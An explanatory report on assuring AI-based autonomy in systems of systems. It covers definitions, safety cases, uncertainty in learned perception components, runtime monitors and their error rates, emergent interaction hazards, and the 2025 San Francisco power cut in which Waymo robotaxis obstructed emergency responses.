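# Assuring AI-based autonomy in systems of systems, and why a reduction in risk is hard to show

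## What is a system of systems, and what does it mean to assure one?

A system of systems is a set of systems that are each useful and managed on their own, and that together do something none of them does alone. Examples include the Internet, an electricity grid with many producers, and city traffic. Engineers have worked with systems of systems for decades. More recently, the owners of the parts, called constituent systems, have begun to equip them with artificial intelligence (AI) so that they sense their surroundings, decide and act without a human operator. A robotaxi may pass every test its maker can think of and still encounter an ambulance service, traffic signals and rival robotaxis that its maker has never worked with. Assurance is the work of giving people on the street the good reason they want to believe that the combination is safe.

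### What counts as a system of systems

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998) sets two tests for a system of systems. Operational independence means that if someone takes the whole apart, each part can still do useful work for its own customers. Managerial independence means that different owners acquire the parts separately and keep running them for their own purposes while the whole exists. Without these tests, the term would exclude almost nothing. Even a personal computer would count, because its disk drive, monitor and processor are each systems.

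Road traffic in a city passes both tests. A bus company runs buses, the city runs signals, a health service runs ambulances, households drive cars and a software firm sells a navigation service. If the navigation service stopped working, the buses would still carry passengers. The bus company has no say in when the city reprograms its signals, and neither chooses which cars households buy.

Three further characteristics usually accompany the two kinds of independence. Development is evolutionary. A traffic system, for example, is never finished, and the whole changes whenever one owner changes a part. Behaviour is emergent, which means that it arises from the interaction of the parts and not from any one part alone. Adler, Elberzhager and colleagues give the traffic jam as a simple example in *A Research Roadmap for Trustworthy Dynamic Systems of Systems*, the main report of the German research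 project DynaSoS. A jam travels against the direction of the cars and can outlast the accident that started it. The parts are also geographically distributed, so they mostly exchange information rather than power or material.

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (2025), the entry on Maier's paper in the online systems engineering handbook SEBoK, credits him with all five characteristics, as engineers commonly do. But Maier's paper uses only the two kinds of independence to decide what counts as a system of systems, and it expressly argues against using distance as a criterion. Radars and missile batteries under separate commands form a system of systems even if they are all on one ship. If a single owner takes over the same equipment and removes whatever would let the pieces work alone, it is no longer a system of systems, however far apart the pieces are. This emphasis on independence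 is right for assurance, because a separate owner can refuse to give an engineer test results, whereas distance does not prevent the engineer from demanding them from a supplier.

In practice independence comes in degrees. Lukkien and Tretmans (2025), in *Vision and Outlook on Systems-of-Systems in the High-Tech Equipment Industry*, point to a machine on a production line whose owner hands part of its management over to the owner of the line. They also sort systems of systems by how much authority sits at the centre, in four types, of which Maier had three:

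- In a directed system of systems, a central body manages the parts towards a set purpose. The parts could run alone but normally follow orders, as in most national air defences.
- In an acknowledged one, the type that Maier did not have, owners contribute resources that they have negotiated and keep control of their own systems. A production line with machines from several makers is of this type or the directed one.
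- In a collaborative one, the centre cannot compel anybody. The body that writes the Internet's standards has no power to enforce them, and the large carriers can only refuse traffic that breaks them.
- A virtual one has neither a central authority nor an agreed purpose. Maier's examples are national economies and the World Wide Web.

Maier placed the intelligent road transport planned in the 1990s between collaborative and virtual, because governments, firms and travellers would pursue conflicting aims and no American body controlled the standards. He thought the classification mattered because builders who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one have less control than they believe. The designer of a directed system can, up to a point, require a part to act against its own interest, but nobody can count on that in a collaborative system. A safety argument that assumes every vehicle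 gives way when signalled to therefore depends on somebody having the power to make the vehicles do so.

### Autonomy, risk and the assurance case

Having independent owners is different from being autonomous, although some authors, including Lukkien and Tretmans, use "autonomy" for both. A bus with a driver is independent of the signal network but has no autonomy in the sense that concerns AI. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics and Autonomous Systems* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025), a report on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, defines autonomy as a system's ability to reach its goals without being steered from outside. Under this definition, a system is autonomous if it makes and carries out decisions "without full, direct human control". This allows for degrees of autonomy, and an older scale cited in the report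 has ten levels. AI-based autonomy is autonomy supplied by learned or knowledge-based AI components.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to harm if circumstances are unlucky. A bus that moves with a door open is in a hazardous state, and the harm follows if a passenger is leaning on that door. Risk, in the definition of Adler and colleagues, combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply each kind of accident's frequency *p* by its severity *s* and add up the results:

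R = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …

A risk reduction is then the difference R₀ − R₁, where R₀ is the baseline risk without the safety mechanism and R₁ is the risk with it. In an invented example, ten passengers per hundred million journeys fall out of a moving bus that has no door interlock. With the interlock, only two fall out, but the device sometimes stops the bus abruptly, which makes three standing passengers fall. If all these falls are equally severe, the reduction is five falls per hundred million journeys, not eight, because R₁ includes the harm the interlock causes. Adler and colleagues warn that risk is hard to formalise and measure, partly because people disagree about how bad a given harm is.

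Assurance means providing justified confidence that a system has a property it needs, such as safety. As Abeywickrama and colleagues describe it, the work includes complying with standards, obtaining certificates, and verification and validation, which is to say checking that engineers built the system as specified and that the specification was the right one. An assurance case sets out the resulting reasons as a structured argument with evidence; a case about safety is a safety case. In miniature, one for the bus door might read:

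- Claim: the bus does not pull away while a door is open.
- Argument: two independent sensors watch each door, and the motor receives power only if both report "closed", so the bus can pull away with an open door only if both sensors fail together.
- Evidence: the wiring diagram, failure records for this type of sensor, and a test in which engineers disabled each sensor in turn.

A good reviewer will first question the claim that the sensors are independent. If both share a power supply, or if ice can block both, a single event can disable them. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a test that disables one sensor at a time cannot reveal it. The case also depends on unstated assumptions, such as that the bus company replaces worn sensors. The regulators at the British workshop wanted such assumptions stated explicitly, including those about the system's own capabilities and those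 about its surroundings.

### How engineers assure a closed system

Engineers have an established approach to a product like the bus. They start by drawing a boundary around everything the manufacturer designed or bought to a specification. Roads, weather and passengers fall outside it, and the manufacturer describes them by stating the range of conditions in which the bus is meant to work. For an autonomous vehicle, this statement is called the operational design domain, and it covers the places, weather, speeds and traffic for which the makers designed the vehicle.

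The next step is hazard analysis, in which a team goes through the functions of the bus one by one and asks what would happen if each failed, acted too late or acted when it shouldn't. For each dangerous case, the team identifies the possible causes and the harm that could result, then sets a requirement, which is stricter for more severe harm. Many industries grade these requirements in levels, such as the automotive safety integrity levels that car makers use.

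Where the team cannot know which conditions will hold, it assumes the worst ones inside the boundary. Stopping distance shows the method. A vehicle with speed *v*, reaction delay *t* and deceleration *a* stops within

d = vt + v²/2a.

Suppose the bus travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres an hour. With a delay of 0.2 seconds and a dry-road deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, it needs about 17 metres to stop. With the longest delay the software can produce, say 0.5 seconds, and half the deceleration on a wet road, it needs 35 metres. A cautious team designs for 35 metres and accepts that the bus will be less efficient because it will often keep a larger gap than conditions require. The team then doesn't need to predict the weather or the processor's load at any given moment, as long as its limits on delay and deceleration are correct.

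All this assumes one responsible manufacturer, who can order a supplier to run another test and who knows both ends of every internal connection. Inside a single product, engineers can work out whether the information one component sends is reliable enough for the component that uses it. Adler and colleagues contrast this with a system of systems, where the engineers of the sending system do not know how others will use the information it sends.

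The process ends with approval. Laws set health and safety requirements that a manufacturer must meet before selling a product, and where certification applies, an outside body checks that the manufacturer has met them. This suits a product that does not change after approval and is used in conditions that change little. According to Adler and colleagues, current safety regulation and certification cover only systems that do not evolve and that have a clearly defined context of use. They give the example of an autonomous machine that went on sale before anyone could reasonably have foreseen that people would start wearing face masks. The machine has not changed, but its behaviour around masked people may have become unsafe.

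The conventional method is still useful. When the organisers of the British workshop asked what a safety case for an autonomous inspection robot should contain, participants named many conventional elements, including a systematic hazard analysis, coverage of both normal and fallback operation, and tests in simulation and in the physical world. They added evidence that human operators can step in. But they were considering a single robot. For systems of systems with high risks, Adler and colleagues call the traditional approach, which the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 15026 describes, "probably not feasible". It requires enough evidence for a strong argument, but much of the evidence about a system of systems appears only once it is running. Certifiers would also need to measure how strong the argument is, which is hard. This is a considered judgement, but nobody has proved it.

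### The DynaSoS project

That judgement comes from a project funded by the German research ministry and led by the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering in Kaiserslautern. The project's name stands for "dynamic systems of systems", and it aimed to identify the research problems such systems raise. Seven teams held interviews of about an hour each. Six teams each covered one field (farming, manufacturing, mobility, health, energy or cities), and the seventh covered questions common to all. The roadmap reports 97 interviewees, while *Defining and Researching "Dynamic Systems of Systems"* (2024), the project's later journal article, reports 103. Both give 83 organisations, and the six extra interviewees are all in the cities group.

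Alongside the interviews, the researchers searched a large publication database for papers from the previous ten years whose titles referred to challenges, visions, roadmaps or similar topics. They found 160 documents, kept 91, extracted 241 challenges and sorted these into 58 groups. Seventeen outside experts then reviewed and extended the results in six workshops. The roadmap condenses everything into 24 challenges.

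These numbers show little beyond how widely the team looked. Of the 83 organisations, 72 were German, and the institute recruited the interviewees through its own network of partners. The literature search deliberately excluded papers that present and evaluate solutions, so the 241 challenges record what researchers regard as unsolved, not how well a given safety mechanism works. Some of the interpretation is also the team's own. A companion paper, *Engineering a sustainable world by enhancing the scope of systems of systems* (Adler, Elberzhager and Balduf, 2024), reports that the experts from the application fields often did not know the term "system of systems". The systems engineers knew it, but some found the word "dynamic" confusing, and none raised growing dynamism unprompted. Many interviewees named obstacles that were not technical. Those from mobility thought that incentives and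 rules held back shared transport more than the difficulty of building safe autonomous shuttles did.

The project's classification is still useful, because "system of systems" covers things of very different sizes. It distinguishes four scopes. The smallest is a group of machines that share one task, such as a swarm of weeding robots in a field. In the second, a platform coordinates many systems within a single sector, as when a smart grid matches electricity supply to demand. The third crosses sectors, as in a smart city that connects energy and transport, or a food supply chain that runs from farm to lorry to shop. The largest includes ecological, economic and political systems up to the scale of the planet, with the United Nations' development goals as the example.

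The scopes do not fit Maier's tests equally well, as the team acknowledges. If a single manufacturer builds all the weeding robots to work only with one another, they lack managerial independence, and Maier would not call the swarm a system of systems. That would make the swarm easier to assure because, as with the bus, one maker would be responsible for every part. At the planetary scope, no single maker could have that responsibility, and people could disagree even about where the system's boundary lies.

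The team also revised the list of characteristics. It merged operational and managerial independence into one heading, renamed the other three after the research communities that study them, and added "AI-based autonomy" and "data-intensive systems". It added these two because nothing in the older list suggests that parts might act without an operator. Maier knew this was possible, and his account of intelligent transport mentions automated highways with robotically driven cars, but his definition applies in the same way whether a person or a computer is driving. That mattered little in 1998, but the team argues that the technical possibilities have since grown so much that many of the hardest problems now come from engineering and assuring autonomy itself.

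Data has a separate heading because in many of the project's use cases the main difficulty is now the quantity, complexity or rate of change of the data, rather than computing power. The two additions are linked in practice, because a system without an operator has to assess the situation itself, often using data from systems with other owners, and the learned components that interpret the data add further uncertainty.

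The older characteristics already leave the assurance engineer without control over the other parts. AI-based autonomy makes the behaviour of even a single part hard to predict. Adler and colleagues note that designers often cannot explain in advance how such a system will act in a particular situation. The same technology can also make the whole safer, since a vehicle that understands its surroundings can brake for a danger that no rule anticipated. The roadmap lists both effects under one challenge. AI and autonomy open new ways of dealing with risk, but they make it difficult to "assure that the intended risk reduction is actually achieved by these means".

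## How do data and learning make the parts autonomous, and how uncertain are they?

A bus driver approaching a crossing watches the road, judges what the people beside it are about to do, picks a speed and brakes. In a driverless bus, software has to do all four. *Defining and Researching "Dynamic Systems of Systems"* describes autonomous systems in much the same steps: they sense their surroundings, understand the situation, decide and act. Learned components are used mainly for sensing, and data from other owners mainly for understanding.

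### From the camera to the brakes

A camera on the bus produces a grid of brightness values many times a second, and sensing means finding the people, vehicles and signs in that grid. Developers generally do this with a deep neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable weights. A training procedure runs labelled pictures through the network and adjusts the weights until the outputs match the labels. Given a new picture, the trained network outputs what it detects and where, such as a pedestrian at a particular position.

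The software then has to combine such statements to work out how far away the pedestrian is, whether she is walking towards the kerb and where she will be in two seconds. Other owners' data is most useful at this point, because the bus's own sensors have a limited reach. The city can transmit when the signal will change, the health service can transmit the position of an ambulance, and a rival firm's robotaxi can report a child hidden from the bus's cameras behind a parked van.

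Planning selects a path and speed to suit the situation. Engineers can write much of it as explicit rules about distances and right of way. But *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (Schneider, Reich and colleagues, 2024) points out that developers are drawn to learning here too, because they find good driving behaviour hard to specify by hand. Acting, which means steering and braking, is the most conventional step. A planner that follows every rule can still steer into a pedestrian if the camera software missed them.

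In larger systems, another owner's platform may do part of the work. For example, an agricultural data space can gather information to decide when a field needs weeding or watering, and a service then instructs the robots. Larger systems have more data sources, but the DynaSoS team reports that getting information of sufficient quality is often the bottleneck. Designers also have trouble telling which available data matter for a task.

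### Why engineers cannot check a pedestrian detector like a door interlock

The rule for the bus door fits in one line, and an engineer can read the code to confirm that it follows the rule. "Pedestrian" cannot be defined so briefly, because the definition would have to include a person in a wheelchair, a child in a carnival costume and a man half hidden by a hedge, but exclude the woman on an advertising poster. Fraunhofer IESE's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that developers therefore specify the component by example, collecting sample cases and labelling them. Reading the finished network does not help much either, since its weights do not correspond to rules that an engineer could check one by one. Schneider and colleagues conclude that a learned component lacks a complete specification and that there are no adequate means of analysing what it has learned.

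That leaves testing, which gives an average over the pictures the testers happened to have. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, show that such an average can hide much worse performance in some conditions. They trained a recent object detector on a large public collection of driving images and tested it on 24,650 people marked in held-back pictures. The detector found 65% of the people overall, 65% in clear daylight, 58% on rainy nights, and 5 out of 22 in fog at dawn or dusk. Their method reports the last result as 25%, because it pulls small samples towards a neutral starting value.

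A bus takes many pictures of the same person as it approaches, so a miss in one picture does not by itself cause an accident. The uncertainty about fog is more worrying. If the 22 cases are independent, a standard 95% interval for the detection rate runs from about 10% to 43%. The collection held only one example of a truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Herd and colleagues keep a separate tally for each combination of weather and time of day, with an explicit figure for how much remains unknown. Combining the tallies gave the same overall result as pooling all the cases, 65%, but the stated uncertainty was 21 times as large.

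### Three sources of uncertainty

A scheme that several groups use, the onion shell model, sorts the causes of a wrong output into three kinds:

- **Model fit.** The model has limits even on clear pictures of the kind its developers intended. Gaps in the data from which they built it belong here. If the training pictures contain few wheelchair users, the detector will probably be poor at finding them.
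- **Input quality.** The data that arrive during operation may be poor because of fog, darkness, motion blur or a dirty lens.
- **Scope compliance.** Someone may use the model outside the conditions for which its developers built it.

The distinction is useful because each kind calls for different evidence. Developers can measure model fit before release. Input quality changes from minute to minute, so software has to judge it during operation. Scope is the awkward one, because developers have no representative tests for conditions they did not foresee. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) handles it by assuming the worst. If *p* is the probability of a safety-related failure within scope, and *q* the probability that the component is out of scope, then

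probability of failure ≤ p(1 − q) + q.

The formula counts every use outside the scope as a failure. With invented figures of 1% for *p* and 0.5% for *q*, the limit is about 1.5%, so use outside the scope accounts for a third of the total even though it is rare. The paper's examples of such use are a German vehicle that crosses into France and a redesign of German stop signs. The paper lets *q* grow with time and estimates it from records of where the fleet has driven and how often signs have changed.

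### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper is software placed around a learned model that estimates how likely each output is to be wrong. It bases this estimate on the conditions in which the model is operating, without examining the model's internal workings. To build the wrapper, developers first run the model on labelled pictures taken in known conditions, and a decision tree uses conditions such as heavy rain or a dirty lens to sort the pictures into groups with similar error rates. They then run the model on new pictures, count the errors in each group and calculate an upper limit for the group's error rate. During operation, the wrapper finds the group that matches the current conditions and gives that group's limit as its estimate. A separate part checks whether the model is being used within its intended scope. For traffic signs, according to *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries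 of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022), this part might compare the vehicle's satellite position with the region for which the developers built the model.

The limit carries a stated confidence, often 99.9%. This means that if developers repeated the calibration many times with fresh pictures, the calculated limit would be too low in at most one case in a thousand. It does not mean that the model is right 99.9% of the time. A low limit at this confidence requires a lot of data. Even if the model makes no errors, 200 independent pictures lower the limit only to about 3.4%, and reaching 0.7% takes nearly a thousand.

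An uncertainty estimate from a single picture is often so high that the vehicle would slow down or stop too frequently, so Schneider and colleagues recommend combining several time steps. Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, tested this on 1,307 series of pictures, each taken as a car approached a German traffic sign. They used software to add rain, haze, dirt, steamed-up lenses and other defects, in combinations drawn from real weather records and street locations. They split the series into separate sets for training, calibration and testing, and tested on runs of ten pictures.

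The model misread 7.89% of single pictures. Taking a majority vote over the pictures so far cut the error rate to 5.57% on average and 3.69% by the tenth picture, though part of the fall by the tenth picture comes from the sign looking larger as the car gets closer. Voting helps because some defects affect only some of the pictures. If motion blur spoils two pictures out of ten, the other eight can still produce the correct majority.

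The extended wrapper also accounts for how well the earlier readings agree with the vote and how certain each reading was. In 65.9% of cases, it bounded the probability of error at 0.72%, with 99.9% confidence. Its lowest estimate was less than half that of the single-picture wrapper and applied to almost twice as many cases.

Multiplying the uncertainties of separate readings can understate the combined uncertainty, because their errors may share a cause. If two readings are each wrong with probability 10%, multiplication gives a 1% probability that both are wrong. But dirt on the lens affects every picture in the series and tends to cause the same mistake each time. When Groß and colleagues multiplied the uncertainties, the results were overconfident across almost the whole range. The extended wrapper showed no measurable overconfidence on the test pictures, because it had learned from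 whole series how errors cluster.

This is good evidence that the method works under the conditions its developers calibrated it for, but weaker evidence that it works on a real street, because the defects were artificial and the test pictures came from the same process as the calibration pictures. The researchers also left out the scope check and kept every picture within scope, so the experiment does not cover the border crossing or the redesigned stop sign. And 0.72% is not small for traffic, since a bus that passes a hundred signs a day could misread five a week without exceeding it.

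The wrapper also depends on correct information about the conditions. If a fog sensor fails, the wrapper looks up the wrong group. Herd and colleagues simulated a similar mistake in their own method by moving results from clear days into the tallies for bad weather. This made the estimates for bad weather too favourable, especially for fog at dawn, where there were few real cases to dilute the false ones. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes an alternative for automated parking. The method uses a hazard analysis to find the environmental conditions that matter, then combines these with model and data uncertainty in a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link.

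### Monitors that measure distance from the training data

Unlike a wrapper, SafeML, a family of monitoring methods, doesn't require developers to list in advance the conditions that matter. It compares incoming data with the training data and treats a large difference as a warning. To compare brightness, it calculates the share of pixels at or below each brightness level, once for the training pictures and once for the new data. Plotting these shares gives two rising curves, and the gap between them shows how much the data differ. One common measure of this gap, the Wasserstein distance, is the area between the curves. If a new picture matches the training data except that every pixel is ten units darker, the distance is ten.

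A distance means little by itself, so the software also draws repeated random samples and checks how often chance produces a distance that large. *Keep your Distance* (2022) describes a workflow in which the system collects operating data in a buffer and accepts the model's output only while the distance stays below a threshold. The user has to choose that threshold, and *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists tuning it among the method's challenges.

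In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) put SafeML into a simulated platoon, in which automated vehicles follow a lead vehicle closely and read speed-limit signs. They compared each sign's picture with the training pictures of the class the model had chosen, separately for red, green and blue. A difference in any colour that chance would produce less than 1% of the time raised a flag. A Bayesian network then combined the flag with speed, distance and sensor quality.

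With the vehicle apparently under the limit and no flag, the network gave its "fully safe" state a probability of 42%. With a flag, this dropped to 2%, and the probability of the state calling for a fallback mode rose to 54%. These are the network's own probabilities, not measured accident rates. The flag does change the system's assessment, but it is much less clear how often the flag is right. The paper shows ten cases in detail. SafeML flagged eight, and in two of those the model had read the sign correctly. The paper also acknowledges occasional missed errors and gives no overall detection rate. A monitor of this kind may also flag ordinary pictures, because a single photograph usually has a narrower range of brightness than a large pool of photographs.

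*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) provides proper rates for a system that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One of its three monitors closely resembles SafeML. It rejects a picture if its brightness, colour saturation, number of edges or entropy (a measure of how varied the picture is) falls at the extremes of the training data. Another monitor checks that the aircraft is within the intended approach path, and the third looks for unusual internal values in the neural network. The network made an error in 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures.

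| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Distance from training data | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| Internal values of the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

Percentages are shares of the whole test set unless stated otherwise. Together, the three monitors halved the danger only by rejecting about 41% of all the pictures. Among the pictures they let through, nearly 18% still contained an error, compared with 20% without any monitor. The distance monitor did little better than random rejection. It rejected 19.1% of the pictures and caught errors in 4.1% of the set, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught errors in about 3.9%. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors raise too many false alarms for safety-critical use as they stand.

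The test set consisted mostly of clean pictures, however, and distance monitors are meant to catch unusual ones. When the researchers added mild random noise, the network's error rate rose to 31.9%. The distance monitor let no error through, but only by rejecting practically every picture, including the 68% that the network had handled correctly. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 38.6% of the pictures, and the monitor caught only 6.0 percentage points of that, presumably because this blur barely changes the four properties the monitor measures. A monitor that detects unusual pictures is therefore only a rough guide to whether the network is wrong. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a review of the field, likewise notes that the shifts such methods detect do not always affect performance.

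Distance monitors also miss some changes, whatever the threshold. Suppose the city decides that taxis may use bus lanes but leaves the signs as they are. Every picture looks the same as before, but the right answer has changed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) states that monitoring the inputs gives no signal if the link between input and correct answer changes while the inputs stay the same. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) demonstrated this outside traffic by weakening the link between one input and the outcome in twenty steps. Two standard statistical monitors raised only a few alerts, which had no relation to the size of the change, and some came before there was any change.

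### When reports pass from one owner to another

The bus company could, in principle, calibrate everything described so far itself, but not the robotaxi's report of a child behind the van. According to the DynaSoS team, a receiver of such data would want to know whether it can trust the source, in what context and for what purpose the source collected the data, and whether they suit a different use. This matters because processing discards information. If a platform stores the number of pedestrians per minute at each crossing, a traffic planner can make good use of that average, but the bus cannot use it to decide when to brake. The team adds that nobody has settled who owns exchanged data, which may make it harder for the bus company to insist on knowing where a report came from.

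Even good reports accumulate errors as they pass from one system to the next. Suppose the robotaxi's camera software gives the wrong position for the child in 1% of cases. The city's platform, which merges reports from many vehicles into one map, introduces an error in 2% of cases, and the bus's software, which predicts where the child will be in two seconds, introduces one in 0.5%. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error in the chain is 1 − (0.99 × 0.98 × 0.995), or about 3.47%.

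The answer hardly changes if the errors are not independent. The probability of at least one error is at most 3.5%, the sum of the three probabilities, which it reaches if no two errors ever occur together. It is at least 2%, the largest of the three, which it reaches if the other errors occur only when the platform is also wrong. Adding the probabilities is therefore a safe and simple rule for a chain. Independence matters far more when several sources are supposed to check one another, because the danger is then that they all fail at once.

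The sum grows with the length of the chain. If each of ten steps has a 2% error rate, up to 20% of cases can contain an error. The sum is also a valid limit only if the figures that go into it are right. If the 1% is an average over a year of mostly clear days, it is a poor guide to this foggy morning, when the robotaxi's camera and the bus's own may both be performing much worse. Fog can raise all three figures together, and the overall error rate can then exceed 3.5%.

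The figures are estimates, and their margins of error combine too. *Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (2026) multiplied two scores, 0.937 and 0.862, to get a combined score of 0.808. Allowing for the correlation between them gave a 95% interval from 0.768 to 0.847. Assuming independence made this interval 11% too narrow, and made others in the paper too wide. An error of this size would rarely change a decision about two components, but someone who receives only the two separate intervals cannot correct it. For learned components, there is little evidence on longer chains. Herd and colleagues think that one component's results could feed into the assumptions of the next, but they tested a single component and left the combination to future work.

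The DynaSoS team concludes that a sender has to state how confident it is in what it sends. It also has to specify what that confidence refers to because, as Groß and colleagues stress, an uncertainty has meaning only for a particular kind of failure. If the bus receives "98% certain", that could mean that there is a child behind the van, or that the child is within half a metre of the stated position.

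If the platform gives no figure, the bus company knows only that the probability of an error in the chain is between 1%, the minimum implied by the other two steps, and 100%. It can build its own record by comparing past reports with what the bus's sensors found a moment later. Three hundred independent reports without an error would support an upper limit of about 1% with 95% confidence, as long as the conditions and the platform's software stay the same. Until the company has such a record, the bus can reasonably slow down when someone else reports a child, but a report that the road is clear is not grounds for speeding up.

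## Why can systems that are safe alone be unsafe together?

Car ferries on the coast of Washington state once came to a standstill because drivers could not get rental cars off them. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The motion of the ferries triggered the devices, and tow trucks had to clear the decks. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, a guide to a method of hazard analysis, ask which part of the car failed. No part failed, and the anti-theft device worked as intended.

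Safety is a property of a whole system in its setting, so a part's safety, unlike its weight, depends on what surrounds it. The makers of the anti-theft device assumed that a car with its engine off moves only when somebody is stealing it, which is true in a car park but not on a ferry. Calling the device safe means only that it is safe while that assumption holds. A ferry and a rental car, unlike the parts of a single product, have no common manufacturer to compare the assumptions behind them. *Controlling interactions with other systems*, guidance from the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York, warns developers that a robot they consider safe in itself may still behave unsafely when it meets other systems, including manually controlled ones.

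### The number of combinations

Leveson and Thomas list the conditions under which engineers may study parts separately and then combine the results. The parts must operate independently and behave the same alone as together. There must be no feedback between them, and examining their interactions two at a time must be enough.

This last condition matters a great deal for the amount of work. Among *n* systems there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. To count the larger groups as well, note that each system is either in a group or out of it, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Taking away the empty group and the *n* single systems leaves

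2ⁿ − n − 1 groups of two or more.

Ten systems can form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, while twenty can form 190 pairs and 1,048,555 groups. A team that spent one day on each group of the ten would need nearly three years, and the systems' owners would keep changing them during that time. One day per group is also optimistic, because if each system can be working normally, working poorly or switched off, the full set of ten has 59,049 combinations of states.

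In most of these groups, the members cannot influence one another, so engineers can discard them. But engineers have to know which groups to discard, and few people would have kept the pair of a ferry and an anti-theft device. *Defining and Researching "Dynamic Systems of Systems"* concludes that engineers can hardly monitor all possible interactions even in a small system of systems.

### A lane change and a distant traffic jam

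The same article gives an example of feedback in which one vehicle's lane change causes a traffic jam several kilometres away. A simplified calculation shows how. Cars are driving in line at 50 kilometres an hour, 25 metres apart, when another car moves into the lane and the driver behind it slows by 1 kilometre an hour. Each following driver reacts a little late and so slows by 5% more than the driver ahead did. After 80 cars the drop has grown to 1.05⁸⁰, or about 50 kilometres an hour, and traffic stops two kilometres behind the lane change. A driver coming round a bend there would meet a stationary queue.

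If each car instead slows by 5% less than the one ahead, the disturbance shrinks to a tenth of its original size after 45 cars, and nobody further back notices it. The two kinds of car differ so little that both would pass a braking test on an empty track. The difference shows only in a long line of cars, where each car reacts to the one ahead. An investigator wouldn't learn much from the car that changed lane either, because its records would show an ordinary manoeuvre and its passengers would have left well before the queue formed.

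### Cheap electricity and the grid "traffic light"

Owners can also cause problems by achieving their own aims. Adler and colleagues report from interviews for the DynaSoS project that owners developed their systems to meet needs that "were not in line with overall objectives". Electricity is an example, because smart grids use changing prices to influence demand.

A hypothetical street has 60 homes, each with an 11-kilowatt car charger, and a transformer that can supply 400 kilowatts. On most evenings about ten cars charge at once and draw 110 kilowatts. Then the homeowners buy software that charges their cars when electricity is cheapest. At two in the morning the price falls, and all 60 chargers start and draw 660 kilowatts. Each charger is within its permitted limit, but together they overload the transformer and the street loses power. The traded price that the software responds to reflects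 supply and demand across the country and does not reflect the state of the street's transformer.

The German energy industry association, BDEW, proposed a "traffic light" for such conflicts, which changes the rules according to the state of the local grid. At green, people trade as they like. At amber, a bottleneck is approaching, and the grid operator calls on customers who have agreed to shift their consumption or production. At red, grid stability is in immediate danger, and the operator may intervene directly and override trades. In Maier's terms, a collaborative system of systems becomes a directed one while the light is red. Leveson and Thomas describe the same solution in aviation, where air traffic control decides landing times for all airlines because too many would otherwise choose five in the afternoon at Heathrow.

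This resolves the conflict only if the operator can foresee the overload. An operator without measurements from the street will leave the light on green until the transformer fails. The software makers also have to respond to amber in different ways, because the overload returns if every charger resumes as soon as the light turns green again.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark, and the outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the city, had prepared its cars to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car first sends a request to the company's remote assistance centre and waits for a person to confirm that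 it may go. Waymo's first public account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

According to Waymo's later filing to the state regulator (2026), the company noticed no particular difficulty for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual number, answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 pm, the company suspended the service and began parking the cars or calling them back.

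A backlog can build up quickly. Suppose, with invented figures, that the remote assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. If 30 arrive each minute, nobody waits long, but if 50 arrive, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the last will wait seven and a half minutes. Stationary cars also slow the traffic around them, and Waymo lists congestion among the reasons its cars stopped that day. The backlog may therefore have caused more cars to stop and so grown further, although no published data show how large this effect was.

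The city's side is in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency filed on behalf of the police, fire and emergency departments as well. Fire department records identify three emergency responses that Waymo cars obstructed:

| Sent out | Emergency | Obstruction | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:18 pm | Fire at the substation that caused the power cut | A car blocked traffic at the scene | Firefighters left their normal duties to move it |
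| 5:14 pm | Ambulance call near 7th Street | A disabled car stopped the ambulance on its way | The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late |
| 5:32 pm | Fire near Grant Avenue | A car blocked a further fire crew | A dispatcher was still on hold with Waymo at 5:53 pm |

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold by their account. Meanwhile, the mayor was texting Waymo's chief executive. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) reports that one message, sent at 5:46 pm, was about the blocked fire truck.

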